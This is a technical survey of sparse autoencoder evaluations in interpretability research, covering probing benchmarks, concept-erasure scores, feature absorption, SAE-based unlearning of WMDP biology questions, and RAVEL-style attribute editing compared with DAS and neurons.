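A comment on Subhash and Josh's post argues that even with an ideal SAE, which has one accurate latent for every feature of the model, a probe with 16 latents might do worse than an ordinary probe. The study probed every dataset at the same layer, where the model may not represent the concept as a feature. An ordinary probe can still combine many loosely related features, but 16 latents are too few for this. Some concepts may also consist of hundreds of smaller features. Another commenter replied that even if SAEs capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones people want, this would still make them much less useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

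Synthetic data can separate these explanations because the features are built into it. On *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark, the best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the known features, while supervised linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent ones. Which concepts a model represents cannot explain this gap, so current SAEs are at least part of the problem.

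Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, traced the problem to the dictionary's directions. They tested SAEs on synthetic data with new combinations of familiar features. A method that searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each vector recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary, but did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder when it used the SAE's dictionary.

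They then had the search method learn its own dictionary and tested it on eight text datasets from SAEBench, with classifiers that could use every latent. On Gemma-2-2B its accuracy averaged 95.79 percent, against 95.62 for ordinary probes and 94.63 for a TopK SAE. The SAE lost to the ordinary probe on seven of the eight datasets, and its lead on the eighth was within the margin of error. The search method's lead over ordinary probes is small too, but it suggests that a sparse decomposition need not reduce accuracy. The datasets have no deliberately withheld combinations of concepts, so they do not test the case where Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect the largest benefit.

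Newer SAE designs have brought little improvement on the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces another design that beat the available SAE baselines on SAEBench's 35 probing tasks, which come from five sources, at both layers and both sparsity levels tested. Its gain on the 113 datasets was only marginal, so a clear improvement on SAEBench can mostly disappear on a broader set of tasks. The 113 datasets are also hard to classify with only a few latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an SAE that averaged 76.5 percent accuracy on them with one latent and 81.0 percent with five.

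### Missing labels and faulty datasets

Another defence of SAEs is that, unlike probes, they can be trained without labels. K-sparse probing doesn't measure this advantage, because it uses labels both to choose the latents and to fit the classifier. The advantage would appear when someone has no labels or does not yet know which concept to look for. In the protein model, for example, latents revealed a functional pattern that was missing from the standard annotations.

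Latents can also help researchers find faults in labelled data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting those. The team removed such differences before running the main experiment. The ordinary probe beat the SAEs on shifted data in that experiment, but its excellent result was partly due to the fixes that the SAEs had helped the team make.

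Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news topics, apparently by tracking the length of the text. A third fired on ungrammatical sentences. Many of these, such as "He will can go", are labeled as correct in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels.

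On the sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, the grammar latent matched the vote more often than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which matched it much more often than logistic regression. But the three were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels and would not have been a better grammar checker overall.

Ordinary probes could find the same faults. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. Running the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text showed that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Finding out what a latent responds to is quicker, because websites such as Neuronpedia already hold descriptions and examples for many latents. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, though. A latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names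 of researchers and scientific authors".

Subhash and Josh still found the work much easier with SAEs. They think the method based on ordinary probes could miss a fault visible only in the second or third most relevant latent, because a probe combines everything it has learned into a single score. They suggest that SAEs might do better in a benchmark that gives people little time to investigate a dataset or model.

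## Removing a concept without harming the rest

A latent can detect a concept well but still be poor for deleting it. For example, a latent that detects French may carry only part of what the model represents about French, or also carry other information, and its probing score may not reveal either problem. Deleting a concept cleanly requires a small group of latents that together represent the whole concept, which Karvonen and colleagues call completeness, and little else, which they call isolation.

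### How SHIFT chooses its latents

The biased profession classifier that Marks and colleagues repaired reads the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They had SAEs for several components of every layer, which gave them far too many latents to inspect. So they first estimated how much each latent mattered to the classifier:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

Here $a$ is the latent's activation value, $m(x)$ is the classifier's error on biography $x$, and $m(x \mid a = 0)$ is its error with that latent held at zero. Measuring the effect exactly would take a separate run for every latent, so it was approximated from gradients, which show, for many latents at once, how the error responds to a small change in each. Only 67 latents had a large enough effect to keep.

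For each of the 67, the researchers then looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. After they ablated those 55 and retrained the classifier on the same biased data, it predicted profession as accurately as a classifier trained on balanced data.

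SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody can supply labelled examples such as male nurses, for example when the data for each class comes from a different source. It is therefore most fairly compared with methods that work under the same restriction. Marks and colleagues tested concept bottleneck probing, which measures each text's similarity to a list of concepts and classifies the text from those similarities alone. It reached 83.3 percent accuracy on profession and 67.7 percent on the worst group, while SHIFT without retraining reached 88.5 and 76.0 percent.

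### Two scores from one experiment

Human judgement is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned the experiment into two automatic scores. Its stated aim was to measure progress in SAEs, not to erase concepts better than existing methods. SAEBench adopted both scores.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) is the automated version of SHIFT, in which a probe for gender replaces the person. The benchmark ranks latents by how much they contribute to the probe's output and ablates the top few. The score is

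$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on balanced data before and after the ablation, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. Suppose these are 60, 84 and 92 percent. Accuracy rose by 24 of a possible 32 points, so the score is 0.75. If the ablated latents also carried much of the information about profession, accuracy might fall to 56 percent, giving a score of −0.125. The figures from SHIFT without retraining would give 0.86.

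Karvonen and colleagues compute SCR on four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. In the reviews, sentiment replaces gender. Every training review of one product category is positive, and every training review of the other is negative.

SCR needs two labels for every text. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs only one, so it works on any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. The benchmark trains a yes-or-no probe for each class and picks the latents that contribute most to each probe. It then ablates one class's latents at a time and measures the damage to every probe. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after someone ablates the latents for class $i$. In terms of accuracy lost, the score is

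$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

(Karvonen and colleagues print each difference the other way round, which would give a good dictionary a negative score, but their description makes the intention clear.) Here is an invented example with three professions, showing how many percentage points each probe loses:

| Latents ablated | Dentist probe | Accountant probe | Filmmaker probe |
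|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Accountant | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Filmmaker | 0 | 3 | 36 |

Probe accuracy falls by 30 points on average when the ablation targets the probe's own class and by 2 points when it targets another, so the score is 28 points, or 0.28. Even a perfect dictionary would score below 1, because if half the test texts are positive, a probe is still right 50 percent of the time by chance after the ablation removes its concept entirely. A probe that started at 95 percent can therefore lose only 45 points.

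A dictionary can score zero on TPP for two reasons. It may spread each profession over hundreds of latents, so that ablating 20 of them barely affects any probe, which is a failure of completeness. Or the chosen latents may represent something all the professions share, so that ablating them hurts every probe equally, which is a failure of isolation. Only the separate averages distinguish the two failures. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both SCR and TPP at the usual levels of sparsity, although Chanin's later audit found both scores unreliable.

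### Why zero is a stricter test than a push

Researchers can also suppress a concept by steering, for example by fixing a latent at a large negative value. With a poor dictionary, this is easier than suppressing the concept by ablation. Suppose five latents each add 2 units along the direction that a gender classifier reads, for a total of 10. Setting one latent to zero leaves 8 units, so ablation removes the signal only if all five are set to zero. Steering can remove it by fixing one latent's contribution at −8, which cancels the other four. Fixing that contribution at −18 brings the total to −10, and the classifier predicts the opposite gender.

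Successful steering shows that one latent has some influence on the concept, while successful ablation shows that the chosen latents contain nearly all of it. Ablation is also a stricter test of whether the latents isolate the concept from other information. If five latents carry the concept, steering can use only the cleanest one and push it hard, but ablation has to zero all five, which also removes whatever else they carry.

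SAEBench's version is also strict because it keeps the reconstruction error, so any gender information the dictionary failed to capture remains and lowers the score. It applies the classifiers directly to the edited activation vector and never runs the language model on it. A good score therefore shows only that the ablation removed the information those classifiers were using at one layer, not that the model would write differently.

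### Feature absorption

Removing a latent that seems to match a concept cleanly can still leave part of the concept in the activations. The best-studied reason is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

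In synthetic data built from four features with perpendicular directions, an SAE with four latents recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently. The only change in the next test was that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, as the word "short" occurs only together with the property of starting with S. The latent for feature 0 then stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features.

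This helps the SAE in the same way as a combined latent for French and code. The SAE can reconstruct an input that contains both features with one active latent instead of two, and the reconstruction is no worse because feature 1 never appears alone.

The same thing happens in real models. In one SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appears to stand for "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and an ordinary probe detects the S in the word's activation vector. Latent 1085, which stands for the word "short" itself, fires instead. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the probe's (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's), but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

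To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and ablated latents one at a time. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Suppose someone tries to delete "starts with S" by ablating latent 6510. This works for most S words, but it changes nothing for "short", where latent 6510 is already at zero and latent 1085 encodes the first letter instead. Ablating latent 1085 as well would complete the deletion, but it would also remove the model's representation of the word "short". Absorption thus forces a choice between removing a concept completely and leaving others intact. The same could happen with gender if a general latent for women did not activate on "actress"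 because that word had its own latent.

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens on which absorption occurs}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

A token counts as absorbed only if none of the main latents for the letter fire and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has a clearly larger effect on the spelling than any other. This misses cases where a main latent fires weakly or several other latents contribute to the effect, so they consider the measured rate an underestimate. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, but changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

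SAEBench also counts partial absorption. For each token, it measures how much the main latents and the absorbing latents contribute along the probe's direction, and reports the absorbing latents' share of the total. If the main latents contribute 3 units and the absorbing latents 1, the score is 0.25. This version works at every layer, whereas the original does not work in Gemma-2-2B's later layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to another token and ablating latents on the word itself has little effect. SAEBench is also more permissive, since with its published settings any latent besides the main ones that adds even slightly to the probe's direction can count as absorbing.

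*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that absorbing latents almost always overlap with the general latent's concept without lying inside it, so the usual picture of a specific concept contained wholly in a general one may be too simple. In one SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and more specific latents, such as one for "st", fired in its place. Each absorbing latent typically accounts for only about 1 percent of what the main latent misses. At that rate, ablating another 20 latents would cover only about a fifth of the missed tokens, and would damage whatever else those latents represent.

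### Unlearning dangerous biology

Unlearning means making a trained model lose some knowledge while it keeps the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to do this with SAE latents. They targeted the biology part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics such as viral genetics and bioterrorism. Because guessing gets about one answer in four right, they kept only the questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. To measure side effects, they tested the model on history, geography, computer science and human ageing questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and checked how much worse it became at predicting ordinary web text.

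The experiments began with one latent in Gemma-2B that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model gave the right answer, A, with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference. Clamping it, which means fixing it at a negative value whenever it fired, began to work at around −10. By −20 the model chose C, also with a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on the unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp went beyond −30.

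The model had become confident in a wrong answer. If it had only lost the knowledge, it would have spread its guesses over the four options. Zero ablation of the five latents may well have failed because other latents carried enough of the knowledge to answer the question, though Farrell and colleagues did not establish this.

To remove more of the subject, Farrell and colleagues discarded latents that fired often on Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they fired on papers related to bioweapons, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which uses no SAE and instead fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled activations while ordinary text produces the usual ones. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping could lower accuracy on the dangerous questions about as much as RMU did. It did more harm than RMU to accuracy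 on unrelated MMLU questions, but less harm to the model's ability to predict web text. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve a great deal.

They also tested whether the directions in the dictionary mattered. They used the chosen latents only to decide when to intervene, then pushed the activations along the directions of random latents. This worked much less well than the original method on Gemma-2-2B, but equally well on the older Gemma-2B. The Gemma-2B result suggests that the SAE was useful there only for detecting when to intervene, and that almost any large disturbance would then have worked.

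SAEBench turns the method into a score by trying 16 combinations of settings on each SAE. It keeps those that preserve at least 99 percent of accuracy on the MMLU questions and reports the lowest accuracy on the dangerous questions. The score therefore describes the best qualifying result, not a typical one. It also covers only one subject, because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on other unlearning tests for SAEBench to measure a loss of knowledge.

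### Acting only when the subject comes up

Several later methods beat RMU, mostly by being more selective about when they intervene. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) monitored ten biology latents. When any of them fired strongly enough, they clamped one latent associated with refusing requests. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 58.6 to 27.2 percent, close to guessing, compared with 31.5 percent for RMU.

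Whether this counts as a win depends on how one weighs the side effects. Khoriaty and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of above-chance accuracy that the model kept on harmless questions by the share that it lost on dangerous ones. Their method scored 0.88 × 0.94, or 0.82, and RMU scored 0.81. But their method lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.1 to 53.5 percent, while RMU did not lower it. A requirement to keep 99 percent of MMLU accuracy would therefore rule out their method.

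Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, found the opposite under such a requirement. Their method measures the share of tokens in a prompt on which any of the chosen latents fires. If that share is higher than in 95 percent of ordinary texts, the method clamps all the chosen latents on every token. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. On questions that Gemma-2-2B had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 29.6 percent with this method, compared with 50.0 for RMU and 59.2 for the clamping method of Farrell and colleagues. All three methods kept at least 99 percent of accuracy on the unrelated questions.

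This is an improvement at suppressing answers, but it is weaker evidence that the dictionary is useful. A large part of the change from Farrell and colleagues' method is a rule for recognising the subject, which doesn't need an SAE. Ordinary probes usually detect concepts at least as well as latents do, and the main comparison did not include a method that used a probe as the trigger.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) went further in the same direction by training a linear detector on SAE latents and having the system reply "I don't know" whenever the detector fired. Two small models' accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from about 32 percent to zero, while their MMLU accuracy dropped by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The WMDP score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing because the system declines to answer, and the method does not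 delete the concept from the model or its activations. Some false alarms came from a latent that responded to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the training examples on cybersecurity.

A second test in the same paper shows that a model can suppress facts without behaving as if it had never learned them. The test uses facts about fictitious authors, so researchers can train a comparison model that never saw those facts. Li and colleagues' method suppressed the facts better than any of the fine-tuning methods, but did worse than all of them on a measure of how closely the model's behaviour matched the comparison model's.

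None of these methods changes the original weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch the intervention off. The knowledge may be recoverable even with the intervention on. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports recovering at least 90 of 91 answers that clamping had suppressed. Suppression may still be enough for a company that serves a model over the internet and keeps the weights private.

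### Changing the weights

Other researchers use the dictionary to guide fine-tuning. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) does this because clamping can distort activations and offers little protection against jailbreaks. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) select latents that fire much more on dangerous text than on related harmless text. They then train the model to suppress those latents on the dangerous text while preserving its activations on the harmless text, and the finished model needs no SAE.

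On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP cut accuracy on the dangerous biology questions from 68.3 to 30.9 percent, and RMU cut it to 34.5 percent. The methods differed more on harmless biology, where accuracy fell from 76.8 to 74.1 percent with CRISP and to 67.8 percent with RMU. On Gemma-2-2B, RMU removed slightly more of the dangerous knowledge, but CRISP again did less damage to harmless biology. Both methods change the weights, so comparing them gives better evidence than the gated methods do that latents can help separate a dangerous subject from related ones.

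The result is less clear for cybersecurity. Ashuach and colleagues compute an overall score from how well a model forgets the dangerous material, keeps its general knowledge and its harmless knowledge of the same field, writes fluently, and stays on topic. On Gemma-2-2B, CRISP scored 49.0 and RMU 44.8, but the unmodified model scored 52.6. CRISP lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions by less than seven points, which did not offset the drop in writing quality in the overall score.

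## Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Separating two facts about the same thing can be harder than separating two subjects. When a language model reads "Paris", its activation vector at that word carries the city's country, continent and language. Changing only the country requires finding the part of the vector that carries it and leaving the rest alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), a benchmark that measures how well a method does this.

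### Giving Paris the country of Tokyo

Suppose someone has picked out the latents that seem to represent a city's country. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the values of the chosen latents at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" and, at "Paris", replace the values of those latents with the recorded ones.
3. Decode the result, put it back into the model and let the model finish the sentence. The answer should now be Japan.
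4. Make the same edit on "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It uses only values that the model produces on real text, unlike clamping a latent at −20, but the model may never have combined the country value from Tokyo with the other values from Paris.

The cause score is the share of edits after which the target attribute takes the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of edits after which another attribute keeps its own value, averaged over all the other attributes. The disentanglement score is the mean of the two:

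$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

In a hypothetical example, an edit targets the country in 100 pairs of cities. The model gives the new country in 80 pairs, so the cause score is 80 percent. The language stays the same in 50 pairs, the continent in 60 and the latitude in all 100, so the isolation score is the average, 70 percent. The disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, 75 percent.

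A useless edit scores about 50 percent on this scale. Changing nothing gives a perfect isolation score and a cause score of zero, while copying the whole vector ideally gives the reverse, so it helps to look at the two scores separately.

A perfect score can also require the model to give contradictory answers, such as that Paris is in Japan but still in Europe. If the model computes the continent from the country at a later layer, changing the country will also change the continent, even if the decomposition is correct.

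### Learned subspaces

RAVEL covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type of entity has four to six attributes, such as a laureate's field and birth year or a verb's past tense. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 2,800 of these entities, using prompts that the model answers correctly about 95 percent of the time.

Their strongest methods build on distributed alignment search (DAS), which does not start from a ready-made dictionary. It learns a few directions for one attribute from examples of successful edits. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the edit is

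$$x' = x + W^{\top}W\,(s - x)$$

where $x$ is the vector for Paris and $s$ the vector for Tokyo. The edit gives Paris Tokyo's values along the learned directions and changes nothing perpendicular to them. In two dimensions, let Paris be (2, 1), Tokyo (1, 3) and the only learned direction (0.6, 0.8). Paris measures 2 along that direction and Tokyo measures 3, so the edit adds one unit of it and gives (2.6, 1.8). Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), Paris measures 1 both before and after.

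The directions start out random. During training, the edit is run on many pairs, and the directions are adjusted until the model gives the desired answers. The model's own weights stay fixed. Plain DAS trains the edit only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also trains it to keep the model's answers about the other attributes the same.

One test used entities absent from training, and another used unfamiliar prompts. The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types.

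| Method | What it copies | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Components that help predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Latents that help predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | A subspace that linear classifiers rely on | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | Neurons trained for cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
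| Masked neurons, multi-task | Neurons trained for cause and isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | A subspace trained for cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | A subspace trained for cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE did about as well as an edit that changes nothing, and for some attributes its edits had almost no effect. On new cities, editing its language latents left the other attributes intact 92 percent of the time but changed the language only 5 percent of the time. Editing its country latents changed the country 70 percent of the time but left the other attributes intact only 40 percent of the time.

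This comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage in two ways. Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, but they chose neurons by trying edits and keeping the neurons that worked. The SAE's edits also had to pass through its imperfect reconstruction, as they acknowledge. The SAE's low score could therefore come from the dictionary, the method of selecting latents or the reconstruction.

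MDAS had the best average, but on new verbs it scored 49.5 percent, below plain DAS. It changed the past tense of those verbs in about 1 percent of cases. Almost every verb has its own past tense, so a subspace learned from some verbs may not help much with new ones.

No method could separate certain pairs of attributes. MDAS could separate a city's language from its continent, the pair in Huang and colleagues' Paris and Tokyo example, but not language from country or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, although their training objectives differed. This suggests that the cause is in the network, which may store the two attributes together or derive one from the other. But all five methods select neurons or linear subspaces, so they could also share a limitation.

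### SAEs against neurons

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the difference in selection by using the same method for neurons and for four publicly available SAEs. In each case, they trained a mask on edits to choose which parts to copy. The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 small is an old and weak model, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only the 40 cities that the model answered correctly about and whose names are a single token.

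The table shows disentanglement scores for edits to the country, in percent. Scores for edits to the continent were within five points of these.

| Dictionary | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE (standard design) | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the model's output | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve output and later layers | 59 | 44 |

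Of the SAEs, only OpenAI's did about as well as the neurons. In layer 1, editing either the OpenAI SAE's features or the neurons changed the country almost every time, but left the continent unchanged only about half of the time. The other SAEs did worse partly because their reconstructions were less accurate. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 vector with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction and edited nothing, the model could answer only about half of the questions about the cities. With the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction, it could still answer 95 percent.

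The DAS result shows that linear directions can separate the two attributes for these 40 cities. The training and test pairs came from the same cities, so the result does not show that these directions would work on others.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeats the comparison on larger models. Its causal-variable track defines a simple algorithm for each task, with variables such as "the city's country". A method must identify which part of the network's activations corresponds to a given variable. The benchmark then swaps the variable's value in the algorithm and the matching part of the network's activations, and counts how often the algorithm and the network give the same output. For the RAVEL cities, the swap should change the answers to half of the questions and leave the rest unchanged.

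These are the percentages at each method's best layer:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Masked neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Masked SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Masked principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

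SAE latents scored a point higher than neurons in two of the six columns, but lower in all six when scores were averaged over all layers. For the country attribute in Gemma, they did no better than copying the whole vector. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large public collections, so poor training is a less likely explanation here than in the original RAVEL study, which trained its own SAEs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for locating variables that researchers have already specified. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues instead use RAVEL to compare SAEs with one another.

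### A dictionary made of averages

Makelov and colleagues computed their supervised dictionary from average activations, without training it on edits. Their sentences look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the two names first appear. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation vector over sentences with Mary as the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. For each sentence, the overall average plus its three attribute directions comes close to the full activation vector.

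To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, they subtract Mary's direction and add Anna's. They then compare the model's next word with the word it gives when they insert activations from a real sentence about Anna. The two words matched more than 80 percent of the time for every attribute and every part of the network they edited. For the giver's name, this is weaker evidence that the edit works, because the unedited model often gave the same word.

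The SAEs had an easier test than in RAVEL in one respect, because Makelov and colleagues did not require the same latents to carry an attribute in every sentence. For each edit, a search chose which latents to remove and add to bring the vector as close as possible to the target. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the recipient, by editing up to six latents. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more, and some of those edits replaced nearly everything in the reconstruction. The web-text SAEs gave about as much control as task-trained SAEs whose directions stayed random during training. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

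They also found one reason an SAE can miss an attribute that matters. One part of the network carries both names, and removing either has a similar effect on the answer. The SAEs there learned many latents for recipients but few for givers. The recipient directions were slightly longer, so leaving them out would add more reconstruction error. When the researchers shrank the recipients' part of the activations, the SAEs found more of the givers. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. SAE training favors what is large in the activations, but the model's answer can depend just as much on something smaller.

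### Whether the learned map adds structure of its own

Chaudhary and Geiger, like Mueller and colleagues, treat DAS as a "skyline", a high mark against which to measure methods that learn their features without labels. But DAS trains on the kind of edit that the test later scores, so it might create a separation that the network does not have. If DAS separates country from continent and an SAE does not, the SAE has not necessarily missed a separation in the network.

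This matters for the claim that SAEs failed to find something that was there. It matters less for someone who only wants to edit facts, because the edit works either way. It also doesn't explain the SAEs' poor results against neurons, since both were tested with the same kind of learned mask.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network and an algorithm can be any reversible function, then any network that solves a task maps perfectly onto any algorithm that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions, chiefly that each layer's activations still identify the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

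The vector for Paris gives an idea of why this holds. It identifies the city, so a flexible enough map can look up the country by itself and store it in a separate coordinate. When someone changes that coordinate to Japan, the map can produce whatever vector makes the model output "Japan". All the knowledge of which city is in which country could be in the map.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On sentences similar to those Makelov and colleagues used, a non-linear map reached 100 percent agreement with a simple algorithm on randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. A perfect score on this kind of test is therefore evidence about the network only if something limits the map.

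The usual reply is that DAS has such a limit, because it can choose a linear subspace but cannot compute a lookup table inside it. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support. In a model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's ability during training and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. DAS also failed in one of MIB's tests, where it did no better than chance at finding a variable in Gemma that records whether to carry a one in addition.

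But a linear map can still give misleading results. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments it sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a linear edit that sends a signal through a normally inactive route. The restriction to linear maps is also somewhat circular, because researchers use decompositions partly to learn how networks encode features, and a linear map assumes part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis based on their evidence but say they cannot justify this formally.

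Another check is to test on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's score collapsed, as one would expect if it had memorised the names. On RAVEL's cities, MDAS scored 73.4 percent on new cities and 70.6 percent on new prompts about familiar ones, which it could not have done by memorising cities. The results on verbs do not give the same reassurance. Makelov and colleagues use averages, which are also unlikely to invent structure because they are not trained on the model's answers. The team proves that, with enough data, the direction for an attribute shrinks to zero if the attribute is not linearly detectable in the activations.

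### Safeguards in a more powerful method

The concern grows as the methods become more powerful. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second neural network that reads a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses both the tokens to edit and the subspace to copy. They added several restrictions to stop it from gaming the test:

- They hid which attribute the sentence asks about. Otherwise the second network could edit only when the question matched its target and do nothing the rest of the time, which would score well without locating the country.
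- At test time, each edited token takes its new values from exactly one token in the other sentence. During training the network could blend many tokens, and one version that did so had a near-perfect score but failed completely under the one-to-one rule.
- The edit stays within a linear subspace, with 128 of the 4,096 dimensions.
- In one variant, they made the network treat the two sentences alike when it chooses tokens, on the reasoning that a concept's location should be the same for reading it and for writing it.

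The last restriction lowered HyperDAS's average disentanglement score on Llama-3-8B from 84.7 percent to 76.9 percent, close to MDAS's 76.0 percent. Nearly all of the improvement over MDAS depended on letting HyperDAS read an attribute in one place and write it in another. For three-token names, HyperDAS typically read from the last token and wrote to the one before.

The averages combine very different results for different entity types, though. On cities, the restricted version scored slightly higher than the unrestricted one (83.9 against 82.4 percent) and far higher than MDAS (66.9 percent). On verbs, it scored only 63 percent, against 96 percent for the unrestricted version. The evidence that HyperDAS found the model's own representation is therefore much stronger for cities than for verbs.

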